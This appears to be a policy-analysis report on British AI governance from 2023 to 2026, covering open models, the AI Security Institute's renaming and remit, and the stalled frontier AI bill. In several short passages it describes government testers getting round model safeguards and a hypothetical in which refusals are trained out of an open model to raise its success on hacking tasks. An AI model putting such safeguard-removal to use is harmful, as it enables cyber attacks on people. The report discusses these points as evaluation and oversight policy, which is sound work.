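| Threat | 1 | Police use of AI to detect threats |
| Threatens | 1 | AI's effect on traditional patterns of work |
| Risk or risks | 9 | Mostly falling behind, investing too little, or being willing to take chances |
| Security | 10 | Mostly economic security, infrastructure and national security in general |

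Word counts can overstate or understate the plan's attention to risk. The plan uses "safety" 14 times, but four of those uses refer to AISI or its status as a safety institute, and none identifies a particular way in which a model could hurt people. The only "threat" it mentions is one that AI helps the police to find. A search for "harm" alone, however, would miss Clifford's sentence about protecting citizens.

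### The missing discussion of misuse

The Action Plan does not discuss how openly released models could be misused. Its only mention of the cyber attacks, fraud and weapons that the 2023 papers covered at length is a passing suggestion that electronic invoices could reduce fraud.

Clifford came close to discussing risk several times. He expected systems that plan and act towards a goal, like the agents in the Government Office for Science's 2023 scenario, to arrive very soon. He cited them as a sign of how much more AI would soon be able to do, just before describing the enormous economic consequences. He praised AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, for saving the equivalent of 400 million years of researchers' time. Officials had singled out related biological design tools as a danger in 2023. He also recommended AI for science as a promising field for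 investment, partly because of its "security implications", which he did not explain.

Clifford was more careful about data than about models. He recommended that officials weigh national security, privacy and public trust before choosing public datasets to share with AI researchers. Nobody can take back a dataset or model weights once they are published, but he did not suggest a similar check before anyone released a model.

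Kyle had asked for a plan about opportunities, AISI was already studying misuse, and ministers were promising a law on the most powerful models. Clifford was recommending that the government publish its code, which gave him little reason to warn about biological weapons. His silence is therefore weak evidence that officials had stopped worrying.

This explanation is only partial, however. Clifford wrote a section on regulation with detailed advice on how to loosen it, so risk was within his subject. Ministers also treated the plan as their main statement on AI, yet it does not say what Britain expected of a developer about to publish a powerful model. In 2023, *Emerging processes* had at least advised developers to try reversible forms of release first.

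### The fellowship Meta paid for

The government began working directly with open models six months later. On 11 July 2025 it announced the Open-Source AI Fellowship, with a $1 million grant from Meta to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science. According to the UK government's *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*, fellows would spend 12 months from January 2026 in the Incubator for AI, a DSIT team that builds tools for the public sector. They would use open models such as Meta's Llama.

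Officials suggested that fellows could build an assistant that translates sensitive documents for national security staff and runs entirely on government computers. Other suggested projects were planning tools trained on British law and policy, and systems that help emergency crews and NHS staff when the power or the network fails. The government also expected open models to reduce the cost of using AI on a large scale.

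The fellows were in place by 27 January 2026. The UK government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* named five specialists, four from universities and one from the Turing Institute. Some would build models that analyse images and videos so that councils can decide which transport repairs to do first. Others would work on tools that run offline or inside secure networks, for use by national security and defence teams. The government had said in July that fellows would open-source everything they developed, but it did not explain how that would apply to defence.

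In 2023, officials listed private use among the dangers of open models, but these projects treat it as a benefit. A national security translator needs that privacy because an analyst can't send a secret Russian document to a company's servers in California, but can paste it into a model on a machine with no internet connection.

In its announcement, Meta (2025) argued that open-source AI would let the government build tools "without being dependent on closed systems from overseas companies". But Meta is also an overseas company, and it would still decide what to publish next. It also had an interest in favourable policy on open models, and its grant funded the people who would show ministers what those models could do. However, the fellows could choose other open models, and the $1 million grant was small compared with the government's own spending on AI.

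The July announcement also covered Caddy, an assistant for call-centre staff that the government developed with the charity Citizens Advice. Caddy finds relevant passages in guidance documents while an adviser is helping someone with a problem such as debt. The government reported that, in tests on 1,000 calls, Caddy could halve response times and 80 per cent of its answers needed no changes. Six Citizens Advice call centres were using it, and a Cabinet Office team had started using it for decisions on grants.

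The government open-sourced Caddy, so call centres anywhere can copy it. It did not identify the language model that Caddy uses, so Caddy is evidence of openness about code but not much evidence about weights. The same is true of the AI Knowledge Hub, which offers civil servants examples, tools and tips, and which entered its next phase that day with a library of prompts.

Ministers did not commit to using open models for everything. On the day they named the fellows, they also announced a partnership with Anthropic, which develops closed models, to build an assistant for jobseekers. At least in these projects, the choice seems to have depended on the task. Officials wanted open models for secret data and offline use, but were content for a developer of closed models to help build a service for the public.

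### What ministers reported a year later

The government published a progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), the same month. Ministers said they had met 38 of the 50 commitments. They had designated five AI Growth Zones and opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, and about 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities were using Minute, an AI tool for recording meetings.

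The report does not mention open-source or open-weight models, or even the Meta fellowship. It describes the government's tools by the time they save, not by whether others can copy the code. If openness was a large part of the government's AI policy then, ministers did not present it that way.

Ministers had more to report on AISI, which had received £240 million at the 2025 spending review, had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models. They also pointed to its research on AI-driven persuasion and its role as chair of an international network for measuring and evaluating AI. This was more than a token gesture towards safety, and it delivered the first half of Clifford's recommendation 23.

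The second half had made less visible progress. The report doesn't mention a frontier law or AISI's promised statutory status. It says the government has "updated regulation", then describes trial schemes for AI products and extra money to help regulators understand the technology. Going by this report, AISI could examine more models than before but had no new power to act on its findings.

DSIT, AISI and the NCSC had also started a joint research programme on secure AI computing, to keep Britain's data safe. The programme could help a hospital protect patient records, for example, but it would do nothing about a model whose developer had already published the weights.

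### The Sovereign AI Unit

Clifford's last recommendation was a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to get Britain as large a stake as possible in frontier AI. He compared the approach to that of Japan and Singapore in the 1960s, when government agencies built up chosen industries. The unit would invest in companies and help them get computing power, data and staff. In return, Britain would share in the profits and have some influence over how frontier AI was governed.

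This idea of independence differs from Meta's, which was for Britain to build on models that anyone can download. Clifford wanted the country to have important companies of its own, and his plan leaves open whether they should publish their models. A company that sells access to its model may earn more by keeping the weights private, which gives a state that invests in it some reason to want that too. Another company might see publication as the quickest way to win users from larger rivals.

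Ministers agreed to create the unit, which DSIT set up in 2025. In its first year it gave computing time to projects including MACE, a University of Cambridge model that simulates materials at the atomic level. It also put £8 million into a dataset for drug discovery. The next phase, with up to £500 million, began in April 2026 under the venture capitalist James Wise. Computer Weekly (2026) quoted DSIT as saying that the unit would act as a venture capital fund.

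The unit also offers things an ordinary investor can't. In a launch speech, published as the UK government's *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Liz Kendall promised start-ups free use of Britain's largest supercomputers, visa decisions within one working day and up to ten free visas for research staff. A foreign start-up that wanted to become a British company could have its legal fees paid. According to Think Digital Partners' *UK launches 500m sovereign AI fund to scale homegrown tech champions* (2026), companies would also get help with "navigating and shaping" new AI regulation. So the companies the state invested in would have a way to join discussions about rules they might have to follow.

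Neither the Action Plan nor the progress report makes this support depend on how a company releases its models. Clifford did ask the unit to arrange "deep collaboration" between frontier companies and the national security community, and ministers promised to help build those relationships. Security officials might use these relationships to discuss a risky release privately, but the public commitment was to partnership and did not mention checks before release.

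### Using open models and endorsing their release

When a British department downloads a model that Meta has already published, it doesn't give fraudsters or anyone else access to anything new. Using open models in public services therefore adds no marginal risk from release by itself, and it need not conflict with the warnings of 2023. A minister would be taking a much larger step by urging a frontier company to publish the weights of its most capable model, or by offering it public money on condition that it did so.

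A government that builds its services on open models has a reason to want developers to keep publishing them, and its use of the models may encourage developers to do so. Officials who depend on a family of open models may also find it harder to argue for limits on the next model.

In 2026 ministers began to promote open-source AI in its own right. In February Kanishka Narayan, then minister for AI and online safety, said Britain would become "the home of global open-source AI talent". The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) welcomed the ambition and called for a national open-source lab. The think tank argued that Britain lacked the scale and money to compete with America or China at the frontier, and did not need to.

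Clifford recommended that Britain expand its public AI computing capacity at least 20-fold by 2030. He also assumed that the computing power AI requires would keep growing fourfold each year, which comes to about 1,000-fold over five years. Britain's public machines could therefore support useful research and train several models a year, as he intended, and still fall further behind the largest private ones.

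Narayan went further in June, at London Tech Week. In the UK government's *New backing for open source AI builders*, he said that the best AI tools "won't be built behind closed doors by a handful of companies". He claimed that Britain had always opened up new technologies, citing the World Wide Web and AlphaFold. He also set up a board of ten developers under the age of 30 to advise on policy. He told Computer Weekly that the board would put them at the heart of the government's "open source AI strategy".

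That is warmer than anything Clifford wrote. Narayan was praising people who "ship code" and let others improve it, though his contrast with closed companies makes it sound like a position on frontier models. The projects were modest tools that entrants at a government-backed hackathon had built to find unclaimed grants, warn of roadworks and keep 999 calls working by satellite when mobile networks fail.

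The funding was also modest. According to Digital Watch's *UK backs open-source AI developers with compute and mentoring*, selected projects from the hackathon would share computing time worth just over £500,000, or 160,000 hours on a single AI chip. Running 1,000 chips at once would use that up in less than a week. The fund could help people adapt existing open models, but not build and release a new frontier model.

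## What changed when the AI Safety Institute was renamed?

A month after publishing the Action Plan, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. It would still study the security dangers that officials had described in 2023, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and the loss of human control over AI, and it would get a new team on crime. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so it lost some of its work on harm to society.

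### The refusal in Paris

The government announced the new name at the end of a week that began with the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series Britain started at Bletchley. Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed a closing statement in favour of AI that was open, inclusive and ethical, as well as safe and secure, but Britain and the United States refused to sign.

A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the statement but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and a better answer to "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports Downing Street's complaint that the text did not reflect Britain's position on opportunity and security. Downing Street denied following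 Washington, although the American vice-president, JD Vance, had just warned the summit against too much regulation.

On this account, Britain refused to sign because the statement did too little about security, so the refusal is weak evidence that ministers had stopped caring about security. But the account is hard to check. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that he couldn't pinpoint anything in the text that the government disagreed with, as one would expect if the objection was to something missing. In July, when a member of the House of Lords asked about the refusal, the culture minister Twycross (2025) repeated the explanation almost word for word and gave no example of what the text should have included.

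Britain refused to sign the summit's main statement but did sign other agreements there, on sustainability and cyber security. None of its stated reasons for refusing concerned open models, which the president of the European Commission had praised in Paris.

The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it hoped to keep working closely with American partners and doubted that the industry could easily reconcile environmental goals with its energy needs. The fact-checking charity Full Fact thought Britain was risking its reputation for trustworthy AI.

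### What Kyle said in Munich

Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Axios had already reported the plan, along with a statement in which Kyle called AI a technology to "supercharge, not suppress" and promised to focus on its most serious risks.

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promoted the Action Plan, but also argued that businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it. He described state-sponsored hackers who used AI to write malicious code, and fraudsters who stole $25 million after impersonating officials on a live video call.

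Kyle also reported AISI's finding that in 2024, for the first time, models had matched people with doctorates on sets of chemistry and biology questions. AISI could still get around the safeguards of every model it tested. Kyle used these new results from the government's own scientists to argue that the risks were growing, although answering questions well is very different from making a weapon.

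Kyle was blunter about loss of control than officials had been in 2023, when they reported a dispute among experts. He said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and that "it must be avoided at all costs". He then assured companies that AISI's tests were not a barrier to selling their products.

### The remit before and after

The clearest record of AISI's original job is the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which Kyle's Conservative predecessor, Michelle Donelan, presented to Parliament. Ministers described the new version in the Munich speech and a DSIT press release on the same day, then in a written statement to Parliament and a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, both dated 24 February.

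| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Ministers, February 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Priority for testing | Named in all four texts | Kept |
| Cyber attacks | Priority for testing | Named in all four texts | Kept |
| Loss of control | Priority for testing | In the speech, statement and letter, but not the press release | Kept |
| Weak safeguards | Priority for testing | Discussed in the speech | Kept |
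| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not among the listed priorities, though "cyber-criminality" was | A new team on criminal misuse | Added |
| Bias and discrimination | Priority for testing, under "societal impacts" | Not a focus | Dropped |
| Freedom of speech | Not listed | Not a focus | None |
| Disinformation, persuasion, privacy, effects on democracy | Priorities for testing | Not mentioned as subjects for testing | Unclear |
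| Open models | In scope | In scope, according to the speech, statement and letter | Kept |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

The new name makes the change look bigger than it was, because "security" had taken on a wider meaning. In 2023, officials defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks, while AI safety covered harm caused by AI, whether deliberate or accidental. Under those definitions, a spy copying a model's weights was a security problem, but a terrorist asking the model for help with a poison was a safety problem. Kyle used "security" to mean national security, which covered both. The institute's founders would have called most of the work he described in Munich "safety".

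Kyle could change AISI's remit without a vote because no law had created the institute. A month earlier, ministers had said they intended to give it a statutory footing. Depending on its wording, such a law might have fixed the institute's duties, and a later minister would then have needed Parliament's approval to drop one.

### Was bias ever a priority?

Ministers and officials described the exclusion in several ways. According to the press release, AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) extended this to "issues such as" those two in his letter to Onwurah, which her committee published on 12 March. Both sound like decisions about the future. But in his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the team's work "doesn't centre on" such questions and that the new name reflected what it had always concentrated on. A DSIT spokesperson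 went furthest, telling UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute" (*AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards*, 2025).

The institute's founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under "Evaluation priorities". Rishi Sunak, who launched the institute, had promised that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to LBC's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Freedom of speech was not on the list, so ministers were publicly ruling out work the institute had never said it would do. The closest item was disinformation, and ministers didn't say what would happen to that work.

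AISI had also hired for the social side of its work. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, announced that Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, was joining as a research director to lead work on societal impacts (Hogarth, 2024). AISI's account of its first year listed impacts on society among the five things its tests covered, along with cyber attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents and safeguards. But in the renaming press release, a year after announcing Summerfield's appointment, Hogarth said that AISI's focus had been on security from the start.

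None of this shows how much of the work concerned bias, since "societal impacts" also included persuasion and privacy. Hogarth may well have been right about where most of the effort went, but the institute certainly lost part of its written remit.

In Munich, Kyle defended the exclusion by saying that AISI's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". His argument has some merit. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 pairs of identical CVs, with a man's name on one and a woman's on the other, and the model picks the man's in 530 of them. Scientists can measure that gap, but someone has to decide how big a gap is acceptable, and people disagree about that for political reasons.

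The same is true of weapons. A scientist can measure how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory, but someone else has to decide how much is too much. The founding paper dealt with this by saying that AISI would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. AISI could have reported the 530 on the same terms.

Kyle told Onwurah that other parts of his department would deal with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and DSIT's work on AI assurance. These might help a bank check its lending software. He did not say that either would test frontier models before release, which AISI was unusually well placed to do.

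### Crime and defence

The criminal misuse team was the main addition. It would work with the Home Office on crimes that AI makes easier, starting with the production of child sexual abuse images. Kyle said in Munich that reports of AI-generated material found by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks such images, had quadrupled in a year. The team would do research, including on ways to prevent abusers from using AI, while the Home Office pursued its plan to outlaw tools made to generate such images.

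Open models are especially relevant here, though DSIT's announcement did not mention them, because only the user sees what a downloaded image generator produces. A law against possessing a generator tuned for the crime lets the police act if they find one when they search a computer. Fraud, the team's other obvious subject, was among the harms officials had thought most likely in 2023, so the institute's remit had moved closer to the government's earlier threat assessment.

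The work with the defence scientists at Dstl was not as new as DSIT suggested when it announced a new partnership to assess the risks of frontier AI. Ten days later, Kyle described the work in a letter as already under way, and the founding paper had said in 2023 that the institute would draw on defence and national security experts. The work concerned "dual-use" science, meaning knowledge that can be used for good or harm, such as making medicines or poisons. AISI would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, another government-backed body, and build on the expertise of the NCSC.

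### The agreement with Anthropic

On the same day, the government published an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it the day before. DSIT said the agreement was the work of the new Sovereign AI unit and that ministers hoped to reach similar agreements with other leading companies.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is short. The two sides would explore how AI could help people find government information and use public services online. Anthropic would continue its research with AISI on the abilities and security risks of AI systems. They would also look for ways to work together on:

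- scientific research, using British data and expertise
- a secure supply chain for advanced AI and Britain's future infrastructure
- support for start-ups and universities
- Anthropic's Economic Index, which, Anthropic explained, draws on anonymised conversations with Claude to study AI's effects on work and the economy.

The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding. It specifies no sum of money and leaves future purchasing decisions open. It puts no conditions on how Anthropic releases its models and does not mention open models. However, Anthropic has described its later work on the government's assistant for jobseekers as building on the memorandum.

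The agreement gave DSIT two interests in Anthropic. Its institute was looking for dangerous flaws in Claude while its ministers wanted Claude to help run public services. A bad test result could embarrass the department as well as the company. Nothing in the memorandum suggests that the commercial side was meant to influence the tests, but it contains no rule to keep the two separate.

### Did the work change?

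Critics objected to the renaming for different reasons. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, took the Dstl partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI by the armed forces and security services (Khlaaf, 2025). She warned that these models have weaknesses hackers can exploit, and that an adversary might be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the possibility of AISI investigating such risks, but feared that the models would be declared safe too early on the basis of superficial checks. She argued that proper evaluation had to be independent of partnerships with industry.

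The February documents only partly support her. They describe Dstl helping to assess what models can do but contain nothing about AISI preparing models for military use. Her point about independence is stronger, and she could also have applied it to the Anthropic agreement. She did not mention bias.

That complaint came from British groups. In Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Birtwistle said he was "deeply concerned" that bias had been explicitly cut from the institute's scope, and that it was unclear who would now deal with a range of harms the government had promised to tackle. He cited past scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and thought that neglecting the problem could turn the public against AI. Full Fact's Andrew Dudfield said that if government stopped asking what data went into models, large internet companies would make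 those decisions in private. Kyle said the change matched public expectations and Birtwistle said it was out of step with them, but neither cited a survey.

The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) criticised the rebrand, but its argument supported the ministers' claim of continuity. It argued that the new name achieved little because the institute had always been mainly about extreme risks. The think tank wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI, and thought Britain had merely drawn attention to a body of limited relevance.

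Later writers are similarly divided. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, suggests that the government may have wanted to match the language of its American allies, and finds the institute's fundamental objectives unchanged. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published by Opinio Juris, describes the Paris refusal and the renaming as part of a "sharp turn" away from AI safety. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a narrower criticism, arguing that people affected by bias and other social harms lost a way to challenge AI systems when those subjects left the institute's remit.

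The narrower criticism fits the evidence best. It is hard to argue that the institute moved "away from AI safety" when the minister called loss of control catastrophic in a speech and the tests for weapons and cyber attacks continued. But calling the institute's work "unchanged" leaves out that ministers publicly removed a subject from its list of priorities.

The institute's later work suggests that the cut was also smaller than Birtwistle feared. In April 2026 a team at AISI working on "human influence" published research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. A partnership with Microsoft, announced in May, included research on society's resilience. Both would have fitted under "societal impacts" in 2023. Research on how models influence people evidently continued, although ministers had not mentioned it when they described the new remit.

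### Open models under the new name

The founding paper had put open-source systems within AISI's scope, and Kyle made the point more forcefully. "A security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from," he said in Munich, adding that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". Earlier in the speech he had used DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly innovation can arrive. The Chinese company's open-weight model had startled the industry a few weeks before. Just before giving the instruction on testing, he praised American companies for taking security seriously. He seems to have been thinking of Chinese models at least as much as openness.

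This was an instruction to test, and tests of an open model usually come too late to affect its release. Kyle did not repeat the 2023 advice that developers try a reversible form of release first.

The instruction was also easy to miss. It appears in the speech, the written statement and the letter to Onwurah, but DSIT left it out of the press release, which most journalists worked from. Kyle said in Munich that the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly, although in 2023 the institute's founders had planned to share findings with the public where it was safe. AISI has since published some of its results on Chinese open models, however.

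## What happened to the frontier AI bill?

Labour won the 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models by law. Ministers planned a short bill, postponed it, and then said they would bring in a wider one. By May 2026, when the government set out its second programme of legislation, it had introduced neither. According to press reports, the short bill would have required developers to hand over models to AISI for testing, but none of those reports mentions a power to stop a developer from releasing a model that did badly in the tests.

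### From the manifesto to the King's Speech

Peter Kyle had argued for such a law in opposition. In February 2024, as shadow technology secretary, he said that legislators and regulators had been "behind the curve" on social media and that Labour would not repeat the mistake with AI. According to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*, he wanted to replace the voluntary agreement reached at Bletchley with a legal duty on companies to test their models and share the results with the government. He had also talked about requiring companies to report plans to train models above a certain level of capability, which could have given officials months of notice before a model was ready for release.

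The manifesto had less detail. As Computer Weekly quoted it, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", without saying what the regulation would require. Labour also promised a Regulatory Innovation Office to help regulators update their rules and speed up approvals.

On 17 July 2024 the new government held its first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the laws that ministers plan to pass in the coming session of Parliament. The King said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on people developing the most powerful models, which is much weaker than promising a bill. *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the UK government's official text, names planned bills in square brackets, but there is no bill beside the sentence on AI, which comes at the end of a paragraph about employment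 rights.

Euronews (2024) reported that many people had expected a law similar to the EU's AI Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke found only two mentions of AI in the briefing notes accompanying the King's Speech. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, pointed out that neither the speech nor the notes explained what the requirements would be. Tech Monitor reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the plan, but only as a first step towards a more stable system of regulation.

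### What ministers said the short bill would do

During 2024 Kyle assured technology companies that the law would not become a "Christmas tree bill", Westminster slang for a bill to which MPs and peers attach their own causes. It would cover only the most advanced models and do only two things, according to Computing. The first was to make the existing voluntary agreements between companies and government legally binding. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes the second as turning AISI into an arm's-length body, which a department funds but does not run from day to day.

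The government never published the text of its short bill, so the Tony Blair Institute had to rely on media reports about it. The think tank urged care in drafting the bill, since people disagreed about which risks were most pressing and nobody knew what future systems would be able to do or how best to evaluate them.

In November Kyle told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate in 2025. He said the voluntary testing agreements were working but needed a legally binding element for the leading developers (Tech Monitor).

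Patrick Vallance, the science minister, gave the House of Lords a fuller account on 21 November (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). He promised to impose binding requirements on a handful of companies, put AISI on a statutory footing and consult extensively. The law would deal with the systems "coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today", and existing regulators would continue to handle the use of AI in their own sectors. He also gave a commercial reason to legislate. Leaders in the field had told ministers at an investment summit that some guidelines were important, and he thought companies lacked enough certainty to make progress.

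Later in the same speech, however, when asked about mandatory safety testing, Vallance said that the voluntary model was "the correct one", because it made big companies want to come to AISI. That is hard to reconcile with what Kyle had said the same month. Perhaps Vallance meant that the law would make companies' other safety promises binding and leave access for testing voluntary, but he didn't say so.

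In early December, Kyle told MPs that developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing when the voluntary arrangements became law (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*). On that account, the bill would mainly have stopped companies from abandoning those arrangements. That could have mattered in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked two American developers to withhold new models from AISI. A British testing duty would have given the companies a reason to refuse, though it would also have left them facing conflicting demands from two governments.

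### A developer about to publish

Suppose Parliament has already passed the short bill, roughly as journalists described it, and an American company finishes training a frontier model in March and plans to put the weights online on 1 June.

Whether the testing duty applies depends first on how the law defines the most powerful models. If the law lists companies by name, a newcomer could escape the duty. A threshold based on capability, or on the computing power used in training, would probably cover this model. A threshold that moved with the frontier, as the scope of the Bletchley summit did, might not cover an open model released a few months behind the frontier.

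Britain would also have to be able to enforce the duty. A fine would hurt this company because it has a London office and British customers for its other products, but a Chinese laboratory with no British staff or income could ignore the demand.

Vallance told peers that, under the voluntary arrangements, AISI tested models both before and after deployment. It is unclear from press accounts of the bill whether the law would have required developers to provide models before deployment, after it, or both. This matters for open models because AISI can already download published weights, so a duty to provide the model after release would add almost nothing.

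Suppose the law does require testing before release, and the company hands over the model on 15 April. AISI gives it 100 hacking tasks. The ordinary version refuses most of them and completes 8. AISI's staff then train away the refusals, and the altered version completes 60. The second result matters more because anyone will be able to make the same change after 1 June.

AISI tells the company what it found. The company could retrain the model without some of the dangerous material, offer it through an API for a few months first, or keep it closed. It could also publish the model on 1 June as planned. AISI could make its findings public, but that would alert the people it was worried about to the model. Ministers could ring the company's executives or appeal to the American government.

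The company's own promises might have given ministers more leverage than the test. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers had promised not to release models whose risks they could not keep below limits they set themselves, and ministers said the law would build on those commitments. If the law made them enforceable, a company that broke its own limit would be acting illegally, but one that had set a generous limit could still release its model.

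On 1 June the weights go online, and people in dozens of countries download them. The weights can no longer be recalled, but Britain can still protect the likely targets. The NCSC can issue warnings, and the police can pursue people who use the model to break into networks. If AISI shared its findings in April, hospitals and banks have also had nearly seven weeks to repair the kinds of weakness the model exploits. Without the test, they would have started those repairs only when the weights were released.

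Even with an open model, a testing duty would have given defenders time to prepare, as long as it applied before release and the developer was within reach of UK law. Ministers would have needed a separate power to delay or prevent the release, and they never announced plans for one.

### Postponed, with Washington in mind

In January 2025 the bill still seemed to be coming, because ministers, in their response to the Action Plan, had promised to consult on it. In a statement on the cyber security of AI, republished by the website Parallel Parliament, a minister made a firmer promise of "highly targeted legislation" to place binding requirements on the few companies concerned. The minister attributed this commitment to the King's Speech, although the King had said only that ministers would seek to legislate.

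But by the end of February, Labour sources were telling journalists that the bill, originally expected before Christmas 2024, would come in summer 2025 at the earliest. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* attributed this to three Labour sources and reported that ministers worried about discouraging investment, particularly by American technology companies. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that fear of a backlash from the new American administration had also held the bill up repeatedly.

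These articles give the clearest descriptions of what was in the short bill. Both state that companies would have had to provide their models to AISI for testing. That went further than Kyle's February 2024 proposal, under which companies would have shared the results of safety tests. With access to the models, AISI could decide which tests to run and how hard to try, rather than rely on the choices of companies reporting their own results.

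The delay became public within weeks of Britain refusing to sign the Paris summit statement and renaming AISI. The law firm Lewis Silkin linked the delay to the refusal and saw both as moves towards the American position (*UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US*, 2025). Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, was concerned that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration (TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). In early March, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his own bill to set up an AI authority, arguing that time was running out (Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*).

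The American explanation is plausible, and several outlets reported it, but they seem to have relied on the same few anonymous sources. Ministers later defended the delay in Parliament but gave a different reason.

### A bigger bill, later

In June 2025 Kyle told The Guardian that he would introduce a "comprehensive" AI bill in the next session of Parliament. According to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, the bill would cover copyright as well as safety, and would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which sources thought might not come until May 2026. TechMarketView (2025), a British technology analyst firm, called the new plan a significant shift from Labour's original plan for a narrow law within months of taking office. It again attributed the earlier delay to the Trump administration and to fears that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

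The copyright dispute was about whether AI companies could train models on books, music and pictures without permission or payment. It had caused a long fight in the Lords over a separate data bill, and ministers had eventually agreed to talks with the people affected.

Covering frontier AI and copyright in a single bill had some logic because parliamentary time is scarce, but Kyle had promised in 2024 to avoid this kind of bill. A testing duty would have applied to only a handful of companies, most of which were already letting AISI test their models, whereas copyright set the creative industries against AI developers large and small. Once the frontier measures were in the same bill, they had to wait for the much harder dispute over copyright to be settled.

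On 21 July 2025, six months after ministers had promised a consultation, Lord Holmes asked when it would appear. Vallance replied that the government was still preparing it and that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this". He said Britain could end up with the best regulation in the area if ministers took their time (Hansard, 2025).

Several peers were unconvinced. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, quoted Kyle's Munich remarks that harms from hackers and fraudsters were "happening right now", and asked why the government was not moving faster. Vallance agreed that the matter was urgent and pointed to the Online Safety Act, a new data law and a crime bill, none of which requires developers to submit frontier models for testing.

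Viscount Colville, an independent peer, complained that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model in March without a safety card, a document explaining how a model has been tested, even though companies had agreed to provide one. The omission suggests that companies can fail to keep a voluntary promise without penalty, though it doesn't prove that Google skipped the tests. Vallance answered only by describing AISI's work with companies.

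Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, raised the opposite worry, noting that more than 150 European businesses had just asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act, which they found rigid, complex and bad for competitiveness. Vallance said the EU seemed to want changes to its own law. This supports his case for taking care over a comprehensive bill, but it is a weaker reason for delaying a short one that, by Kyle's account, would mostly have turned existing promises into legal duties.

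By November 2025 the government's language had become vaguer. In July Vallance had said that a consultation would take place. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), the minister Baroness Lloyd answered Lord Holmes's next question on 17 November by saying that she could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill" and would keep Parliament informed about "any consultations". When Clement-Jones pressed her on copyright, she said it was too early to decide the nature or timing of legislation before the talks were over.

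In that debate, Holmes cited an Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 72 per cent of respondents said they would feel more comfortable with AI if the law specifically regulated it. Lord Ranger, a Conservative who advises small AI companies, said the EU's law had contributed to a 20 per cent fall in the number of new AI companies there and could cost a firm with a high-risk system up to €500,000 a year. Ranger's figures, even if they are right, have little bearing on the bill that Labour first proposed, which would not have applied to small companies. The survey also has limited bearing on that bill, because people who want AI regulated may be thinking of job applications or fake videos more than model weights.

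### The King's Speech of May 2026

The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill. Osborne Clarke (2026) counted 37 bills in its *Regulatory Outlook* and found no plans for further regulation of AI, on copyright or anything else. In *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, Jones (2026) called the omission conspicuous because the government had repeatedly committed to some form of AI law.

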